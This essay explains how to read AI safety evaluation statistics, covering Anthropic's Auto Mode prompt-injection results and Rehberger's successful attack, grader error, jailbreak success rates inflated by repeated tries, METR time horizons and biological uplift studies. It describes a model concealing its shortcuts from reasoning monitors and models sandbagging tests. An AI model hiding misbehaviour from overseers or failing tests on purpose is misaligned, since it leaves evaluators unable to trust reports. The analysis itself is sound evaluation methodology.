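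A publisher can also mix two units in one result. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, which reported four failures among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted failures by prompt. The four failures support a failure rate of between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. Readers can't work out the rate per response from the card, although that rate matters more to users because responses are what they receive. For hands-on red teaming, Kaur would count the whole campaign as one trial, because messages aren't independent tests when an expert adjusts each one in light of the last reply.

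Readers can also conclude little from the Auto Mode result about what Auto Mode added. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without additional safeguards was only 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 runs. At that rate, another 2,160 independent runs would produce no successes about 14% of the time, so there could have been no successes even if the classifier had no effect.

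Anthropic's staff made much broader claims. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic saying shortly before the results came out that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack." He also reports that after publication, Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called its article "defeating the lethal trifecta". The trifecta is Willison's term for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted material and send information out. Anthropic's article is more careful near the end, where it acknowledges that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk.

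### An attacker who chooses the case

On 26 August, 19 days after Anthropic published its result, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reported attack success rates of roughly 60% to 80% on a small sample. The attacks targeted Claude Opus 5, one of the three models with a score of 0.00%. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Rehberger ran three versions of the attack five times each, and they succeeded three, three and four times.

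Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger calling the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Even so, luck does not plausibly explain the gap between the two tests. If the attack worked only 4% of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than 0.1%.

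The two results are compatible because a sampling bound limits an average. For example, if a lock has 10,000 possible codes and only one opens it, someone who tries 720 codes at random will probably fail every time, and can correctly conclude that fewer than about 0.4% of codes work. That estimate is still correct if a burglar learns the code, but it doesn't protect the owner from the burglar, who will get in on every attempt.

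Kaur makes the same point formally. Let Q be the mix of cases from which testers draw, and P the mix that arises in use. A clean result puts an upper bound on the average harm under Q, but not under P unless something links the two, because all the harm could come from cases that hardly ever appear in Q and make up most of P. An attacker controls part of P and, after finding one case that works, can send only that case. Running more trials from Q tightens the bound under Q, but without such a link it still doesn't bound the harm under P.

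The attacks in Trajectory Labs' scenarios were designed to succeed, so the scenarios were not a random sample. But according to Anthropic, the attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those in the published results. The zero is good evidence that attacks tuned to one Claude model did not carry over to its successors in Auto Mode. Rehberger, by contrast, was looking for a weakness in the current product, as a real attacker would.

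Attackers can also retry. If each independent attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once. Whether 0.4% is reassuring depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether anyone notices the failures.

Rehberger's attack may not belong to the category that Trajectory Labs tested. Willison later accepted a reader's objection that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction. If so, the zero for prompt injection stands, but Wu's remark about "every attack" looks worse, because users care whether someone can take over their computer, not what experts call the method. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, thinks both numbers can be honest and takes the zero to show only that this configuration resisted these 72 attacks.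 When Rehberger reported the problem, Anthropic replied that Auto Mode was working as designed. Rehberger, quoted in The Next Web, paraphrased Anthropic as saying that Auto Mode is backed by "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee."

### Errors made by the grader

So far the arithmetic has assumed that somebody labelled every run correctly. When there are thousands of runs, the grader is often another language model, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some real cases, and it flags some harmless ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that such a grader reports. For harmful behaviour, it is:

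reported rate = (share of real cases caught × true rate) + (share of harmless cases flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the grader catches 80% of those runs but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. In 10,000 runs there are 100 real cases, and the grader catches 80 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless runs. The total is 278, so the reported rate is 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. About seven in ten of the flagged runs are harmless.

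The error also hides improvement. If the developer halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 2.8% to 2.4%, and a model that never misbehaved would still have a reported rate of 2%. Because harmless runs far outnumber harmful ones, a small rate of false alarms distorts the result more than a fairly large rate of misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Pinterest, where a model labels a daily sample of content for breaches of the site's rules. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of what it flags is a false alarm.

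A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then divides by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In the example, (2.78 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2) recovers the true 1%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimates used in it. If the grader's real false-alarm rate were 2.5%, a reported rate of 2.78% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.4%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 harmless runs that people have checked. Lee and colleagues therefore include uncertainty about the grader in the margin of error for the corrected rate.

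*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, and its model grader flags too many violations. The paper reports the number of violations that a program can verify as a lower bound, next to a higher figure that includes the grader's flags. It uses the corrected rate as a check on both. This is a good arrangement because a reader who distrusts the correction still has the numbers that went into it.

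A poor grader can also produce a 0% rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes one that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The paper concludes that a 0% rate from such a grader can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels. If people had measured the grader's catch rate at 20%, a reader could divide the 0.4% bound for 720 clean runs by 0.2 to get a bound of about 2%. Grading more runs with the same model would not measure the catch rate. For the Auto Mode test, Anthropic explains what counted as a successful attack, such as stealing sensitive data or committing financial fraud, but gives no error rate for the grading.

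The choice of grader can almost completely determine the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) examined attacks that translate forbidden requests into languages with little training data. The attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when graded by keyword matching and 2.7% when graded by a model. Keyword matching typically counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it can count a confused or useless answer as a harmful one.

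Readers often have no way to judge the grading. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of how much graders agreed beyond chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

A rate can be accurate and still mislead readers who assume the wrong denominator. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate" for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The denominator is the number of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. A model with a rate of 60% gave wrong answers to 60% of those questions and no answer to the other 40%. Readers would be mistaken to conclude that the model makes up 60% of all its answers.

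The share of all questions that the model answered wrongly is 60% multiplied by the share it failed to answer correctly. If it answered half of the test correctly, it gave wrong answers to 30% of all questions. If it answered 70% correctly, it gave wrong answers to 18%. Someone who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the error rate among the questions the model attempted. In the first case, it attempted 80% of the questions and got 37.5% of those wrong.

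The firm's measure helps show whether a model admits ignorance, but it can rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. Its successor correctly answers 20 of the questions the first model declined and otherwise matches it. The rate rises to 75%, because the same 30 wrong answers are now out of 40.

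Anthropic's case for Auto Mode uses a similar denominator. Under the heading "Auto mode prevents more harmful actions", the company reports that, among sessions a safety system had already flagged for review, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of Auto Mode sessions. The article discloses that these percentages cover only flagged sessions, but it doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode. If, hypothetically, the system flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 Auto Mode sessions, there would be about six harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and about seven with Auto Mode.

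## From a score to the property it is said to measure

Even a correctly counted rate describes only what a model did in a test. If a model refuses 291 of 300 harmful requests, its developer can report a refusal rate of 97% on those requests. A developer that reports a "harmlessness score" of 97 instead is claiming more, because harmlessness is a construct and refusals are only one sign of it. A model that refused everything, including a nurse's question about a safe dose, would score 100.

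### How far a claim goes beyond its test

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make and distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. A criterion is anything testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook, while a construct, such as mathematical reasoning, can't be measured directly. This use of "criterion" is broader than the older one in psychology, where it meant an outcome that testers already trusted.

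Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is an AI system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Someone might claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The claim about reasoning goes much further beyond the evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad answers reveal little about these. Under their rule, a wider conceptual gap between the measurement and the claim requires stronger evidence.

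Even the textbook claim needs checking. Salaudeen and colleagues find it reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques, including linear algebra. But the contest is for school pupils, and its problems aren't supposed to require university mathematics. A researcher could test the claim without a theory of mathematical reasoning, by giving both sets of questions to several systems and seeing whether olympiad scores predict textbook scores.

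The framework distinguishes five kinds of validity. Messick treated them as parts of construct validity, but Salaudeen and colleagues keep them separate so that evaluators can focus on the ones needed to support a particular claim.

| Kind of validity | Question about the test | Olympiad problems as a test of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover everything relevant? | Do the problems cover enough of what reasoning includes? |
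| Criterion | Do scores predict, or agree with, a standard people already trust? | Do high scorers also do well on tests of common-sense reasoning? |
| Construct | Does it measure the whole property, and only that property? | Could a system score well by remembering similar problems? |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Does the system still succeed when the format changes? |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use scores this way? | Do developers neglect other kinds of reasoning? |

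Content and external validity always need some attention. Criterion validity matters most when the test measures one observable thing and the claim is about another, as with the textbook. A claim about a construct needs all five kinds of validity. Testers can support such a claim by showing that scores agree with other measures of the same property (convergent validity) and don't just follow measures of a different property (discriminant validity). For the harmlessness score, they could check whether models that refuse more often also do less harm in ordinary conversations, and whether the score only reflects a general reluctance to answer.

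Salaudeen and colleagues also examine GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard even for people with access to Google. A developer had presented its model's GPQA score as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. The GPQA paper gives decent support to a claim about a model's ability to answer such questions, since experts wrote them and outscore non-experts. The paper doesn't show that GPQA scores agree with scores on other tests of reasoning, or that they reflect reasoning more than memorised knowledge.

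Salaudeen and colleagues don't conclude that such tests are useless, because a test that fails as a measure of reasoning can still support a narrower claim. This helps readers who can't commission a new test for every question. But nobody has a way to quantify the gap between a measurement and a claim, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective. Two careful reviewers could agree that "harmless" needs more evidence than "refuses requests like these" and still disagree about whether a developer has supplied enough.

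### Defining the property before measuring it

Sometimes nobody has decided exactly what the property is. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that separates measurement into four levels. Their example is measuring the amount of text an AI system produces that demeans social groups.

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.

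2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition that connects the idea to things people can observe. The researchers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They also have to specify how the observations combine, in this case by adding up the occurrences of all the patterns.

3. The measurement instruments are the means of counting, including the annotators, their written guidelines and the procedure for adding up the counts.

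4. The measurements are the totals for a particular set of outputs.

Separating the levels shows people what they are disagreeing about. If a colleague points out that the patterns leave out common slurs, the definition needs to change. If a software bug drops one pattern from the total, only the instrument needs fixing. Hiring better annotators would solve neither problem. Separating the levels also lets more people take part. Someone with a disability might object that the list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", as Wallach and colleagues say happened in their own work. That person could easily point out the omission in a written definition, but would struggle to find it in a scoring program.

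Wallach and colleagues think machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping that use crowdworkers. The tests' definitions are so general that the workers had to rely on their own understanding and might disagree about whether a true generalisation about a group is a stereotype.

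"Harmlessness" can be misread in the same way. One developer may mean that a model refuses dangerous requests, and another that it doesn't insult people or encourage their delusions. Both could publish a score of 97 after measuring different things. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a "concept spec", a structured document that defines a concept as patterns with slots to fill. A pattern for demeaning text might have one slot for a group of people and another for the animal they are compared to. A reader with a concept spec could see what the 97 refers to, but the spec couldn't settle which meaning of harmlessness is right.

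### When attack success rates can't be compared

Developers often use attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another. The attacks are usually jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that these comparisons often do not support conclusions about safety. They consider a comparison meaningful if the underlying quantities can sensibly be compared and the reported rates are valid measurements of those quantities.

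A comparison between two systems can fail even when the same judge, usually another AI model, scores both. Suppose attacks on systems A and B actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected attack success rate based on the judge's scores can still be 46% for A and 60% for B.

Those figures imply different kinds of error. If each system gives 1,000 responses, 500 of them harmful, the judge correctly flags 76% of A's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the rest, so it reports 380 + 80 = 460 successes. For B, it correctly flags 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 450 + 150 = 600. B looks much less safe only because the judge misses fewer of its harmful responses and wrongly flags more of its harmless ones.

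Researchers who tested Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, found that two judges often marked its distinctive style of safe response as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system, because equal overall accuracy isn't enough.

A comparison can also fail because "success" means something different for each method. Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack succeeded 89% of the time against a version of Meta's Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established method. For the new attack, they generated 392 responses to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one. The established method got a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success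 in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The new attack's advantage could come from the extra tries, so the study can't show that the new method is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition can achieve by sending a small Llama 2 model 160 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that makes the output more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the study that had published the requests, single tries succeeded 31% of the time, and the best jailbreak reached 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a sophisticated attack may achieve little more than repeating the request.

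Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly break it in one case, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered the allowed ones would get a worse safety score for being useful. This is a failure of content validity, and neither a perfect judge nor more tries would fix it.

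### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for these weaknesses across the research literature. They started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine experts then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks and scoring method, and the paper's claims.

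About 78% of the papers defined the property they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning the property had many possible definitions or no clear one. This problem was common in benchmarks of alignment, the field that tries to make models behave as people intend. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. About 61% of the benchmarks treated the property as a combination of several abilities. A single total can hide a model's weakness in one of those abilities.

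Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets, which can narrow a test in ways that aren't clear from its name. For example, a no-calculator exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles awkward ones. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

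Of the papers, 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. This figure overstates the support, because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Around a third compared their results with another benchmark of a similar property, and around a third with human performance.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies develop and release without peer review, so it can't show how often system cards have these problems. But companies often cite published benchmarks, and the review does show that a published benchmark's name is poor evidence of what it measures.

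Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, despite its weaknesses. They question interpreting the scores as evidence of logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models also do significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data.

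### Shortcuts that a model doesn't mention

An indicator can also stop tracking its construct once a developer starts training a model against it. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to complete a task without doing the work as intended. The penalty accidentally also applies to the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and openly discusses 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 70 and discusses 30.

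The total number of shortcuts fell by only 30%, because unmentioned shortcuts rose from 10 to 40 while mentioned ones fell by two-thirds. Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts might conclude that the model had become much more diligent.

A count of the shortcuts a model openly discusses depends on both how often it takes shortcuts and how willing it is to write about them. Before the accident, the count was a fairly good indicator of how often the model took shortcuts, because it mentioned nine in ten of them. The penalty changed the model's willingness to mention them, so the same count no longer indicated the same number of shortcuts. Google could detect this because it also had a measure of shortcuts that didn't depend on the model mentioning them.

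### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's "time horizon" is one of the best-known numbers in AI, and people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier* introduces it as a measure of "how long AI can work autonomously" and compares five hours to a workday without lunch. The same passage then correctly defines it as the length of task that a system completes 50% of the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review also reported that people often misinterpreted METR's original plot.

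To calculate a time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimated times instead. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the human task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

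METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the time horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not of how long a model can work autonomously. Its hours are the time a person would need for the task. When a model completes a task, it is typically several times faster than a person. So a model with a five-hour horizon might work for only an hour on a task that takes a person five hours, and would fail about half the time.

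METR also says that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do any intellectual task that takes a person two hours. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelance contractor would be, and the tasks are self-contained with clear success criteria. One of the measure's main creators adds in METR (2026) that a 50% horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task to the model, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

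METR has therefore defined what it measures much more carefully than most benchmark authors in Bean and colleagues' review. Readers misread the result when they replace METR's definition with the background concept of autonomy, which also includes working without supervision and dealing with other people. METR's author notes that none of the tasks involved several rounds of interaction with a human, so even a three-year horizon wouldn't show whether a model needed a manager.

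The number is also imprecise. In January 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but that the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving on these tasks than of any one model's horizon.

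Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures for what models achieve in OpenAI's and Google's own work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR didn't measure those horizons directly, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a forecast of ordinary work.

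In November 2026 METR widened the range of its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, presents evidence on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Newsroom America reports that some of the new tasks are longer and more open-ended. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Research requires the kind of judgement needed to design a useful evaluation, so a test that left it out would cover too little of the construct, one of Messick's two threats to validity.

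### Whether human concepts fit models

Wallach and colleagues report hearing the objection that evaluating AI isn't social science, so a framework from social science is irrelevant. The objection has a serious argument behind it. Psychologists developed concepts such as reasoning by studying people, whose abilities tend to occur in familiar combinations. Someone who can do five hours of difficult programming can almost certainly find a button on a screen and make coffee, so an employer can infer a lot from a programming test.

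The same inference fails for models. METR found that time horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making real coffee has been estimated at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's difficulty for people does not consistently predict its difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AIs hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

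Wallach and colleagues reply that they want to borrow the method of defining a concept and then checking whether the measurements behave as the definition predicts. They don't want anyone to give a model a test designed for humans and interpret the score as they would for a person. This is a good reply because the objection itself depends on such checks. Fithian tested the assumption that human time measures difficulty evenly and showed that it doesn't. The evidence counts against borrowing human tests and their interpretations, but it makes validation more necessary.

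The reply is less helpful to someone who needs to interpret a score today. Cronbach and Meehl's checks relied on an existing theory of the construct, which they called a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues say that AI constructs lack an explicit network of this kind, and warn that the structure of human intelligence may not apply to machines. If two tests of "autonomy" disagree, readers have no settled theory to help them judge which one is wrong.

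Two tests can also agree without measuring the same property. Scores on unrelated benchmarks can be correlated because newer and larger models do better on both, just as taller schoolchildren tend to know more words because they are older. To show that two tests measure the same property, researchers should therefore compare models of similar general ability, or adjust for differences in it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks the convergent and discriminant validity of 56 benchmarks.

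Until better theories exist, evaluators can often make a claim about a criterion rather than a property such as autonomy. For example, they can claim that a model completes about half of the self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. This is less exciting than a claim about autonomy, but other people can check it, and it may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model for that kind of work.

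When a decision depends on a construct such as honesty, AI developers have an advantage over psychologists, who can't copy a person and change one copy. A developer can train one copy of a model to take shortcuts and another to avoid them, then see whether a test gives them different scores even when neither mentions shortcuts in its reasoning. This is close to a direct test of validity under Borsboom's causal account, although a habit that developers train in deliberately may show up differently from one that arises by accident.

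## From failed tasks to an absent capability

Suppose the company's 40 biology tasks in the invented example are a fair sample, its grader makes no mistakes, and experts agree that the tasks measure skill at biology. Even if the model fails all 40, the company can't conclude from the failures alone that the model lacks the skill, because a model can fail at something it is able to do.

Successes are easier to interpret than failures, because a single genuine success proves the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such results lower bounds on what a model can do. They argue that evaluations can't also supply upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance.

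CyberSecEval 2, for example, is a benchmark that asks models to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of programming error. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the software and tools around it. The model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several, so the 5% figure had mostly measured the original testers' software.

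Later work has mostly agreed with Barnett and Thiergart. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) stated that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, treats a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation as a claim about "a testing configuration". It cites METR's finding that, on some agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

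### What the company has to assume

When a model fails a task, the company must assume that its testers tried hard enough before it can conclude that the model can't do the task. How hard they must try depends on who might misuse the model. According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers who are worried about misuse need to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they don't need to find everything a model could ever do. They can probably beat amateurs but may not beat a government. Testers can also give themselves advantages, such as using a version of the model without safety training or training it specifically on the dangerous task. They lose those advantages if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or if someone steals them.

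The company must also assume that its tasks represent what an attacker would do. Attackers choose their own problems, as Rehberger did with Auto Mode, and they can work around a step the model can't do. A model that is nearly good enough at each part of a dangerous job might also learn the rest from documents someone puts in its prompt.

Evaluations can also miss threats that nobody thought to test. Pellat, Bommasani and colleagues, reviewing research on AI and biological risk, conclude that a confident assessment needs both a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test that account. A team can have a robust test and still be testing the wrong thing. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genetic data, that spots a biological threat people have missed, so no human-designed test would have looked for it.

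Finally, the company must assume that the model wasn't sandbagging, or failing on purpose. Testers can try to prevent this by training the model on correct solutions until it gets used to giving them. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known software vulnerabilities, because people can write the examples. It can't work for abilities that no human has. They think this problem matters most when the danger is the model acting by itself, since it might then use skills that its testers never brought out.

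If each of these four assumptions has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%. But it would also be a mistake to assume that every clean result hides a danger. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

### How far a clean result should change a reader's mind

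Readers can use Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a clean result should lower their estimate that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose a reader's estimate before the test is 20%. The test detects the capability in 70% of models that have it and correctly clears 95% of models that don't.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 models have the capability and 800 don't. The test misses 30% of the 200, so it clears 60 capable models. It also clears 760 of the 800 others. That makes 820 cleared models, of which 60 are capable:

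60 ÷ (60 + 760) = 7.3%

If the test caught 95% of capable models, it would clear only 10 of them, and the chance would fall to 10 ÷ 770, or about 1.3%. The result is "nothing found" in both cases, so a reader who doesn't know what share of capable models the test catches can't tell which number applies.

| Chance of capability before the test | After a clean result, if the test catches 70% | After a clean result, if the test catches 95% |
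|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 24% | 5% |
| 80% | 56% | 17% |

The rate of false alarms hardly affects this probability. If the test cleared only 80% of the harmless models instead of 95%, the 7.3% would rise to 8.6%. The probability depends mostly on how often the test misses a capable model and on what the reader believed beforehand. That starting probability should rise with each generation of models, which is awkward for developers because the same result on an equally good test may be less reassuring than it was two years ago.

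A second clean test helps only if it would miss the capability for different reasons than the first. Two independent tests that each catch 70% of capable models would bring the 20% down to about 2.4%. If both tests miss the same models, perhaps because neither team gave the model a search tool, the second adds nothing.

Testers usually don't know the catch rate. They could estimate it by training several models to do a task only when they see a password, then asking colleagues who don't know the password to find out what the models can do. If the colleagues find the ability in seven models out of ten, 70% is a reasonable first estimate, though a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

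### Two inconclusive studies from 2024

Much of the public evidence on biological risk comes from uplift studies, where people attempt a task with or without a model. These studies differ a great deal, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify the design, the quantity researchers want to estimate, or even the direction of the effect.

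*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a study at the research organisation RAND in which 12 teams of three people had up to seven weeks to plan a biological attack on paper. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale. The teams with a model averaged 0.22 points lower, with a p-value of 0.64. This means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

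Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack lay beyond the capability frontier of existing models, but twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval for the models' effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better, so the models might have lowered scores, made no difference or raised them a fair amount.

The study also had trouble with elicitation. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google, and their scores partly reflect its refusals. An extra team of people skilled at getting round refusals scored highest, although fewer experts marked its plan and its members seem to have done well mainly by reading scientific papers. Another team avoided some of the harder biology by planning to outsource it. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged much of this, and wrote that their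 participants' inexperience or the study's design could have produced a null result whether or not the models were dangerous. They had better support for a more modest finding, that no team, with or without a model, wrote a plan the experts considered satisfactory.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts in that half got a version that didn't refuse requests. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

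OpenAI made many comparisons, so it used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This reduces false alarms but makes the study more likely to miss a real effect. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. The usual statistical conventions guard more against false alarms than missed effects, but OpenAI also pointed out that a missed effect may do much more harm when the purpose is to warn of danger.

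OpenAI summarized its result as "at most a mild uplift". It had observed a mild uplift, but "at most" also claims that the true effect is no larger, and OpenAI acknowledged that 100 participants were enough to detect only very large effects. Still, it called the finding inconclusive and said that GPT-4 might help experts. RAND, which also had a null result but a much smaller sample, drew a much firmer conclusion.

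### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Neither study tested whether people could do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, over eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Without being taught how, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

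The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without a model and 40% with one. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who initially thought a doubling was as likely as no effect, and then learned only that the result wasn't significant, should therefore still give the doubling about a 40% chance.

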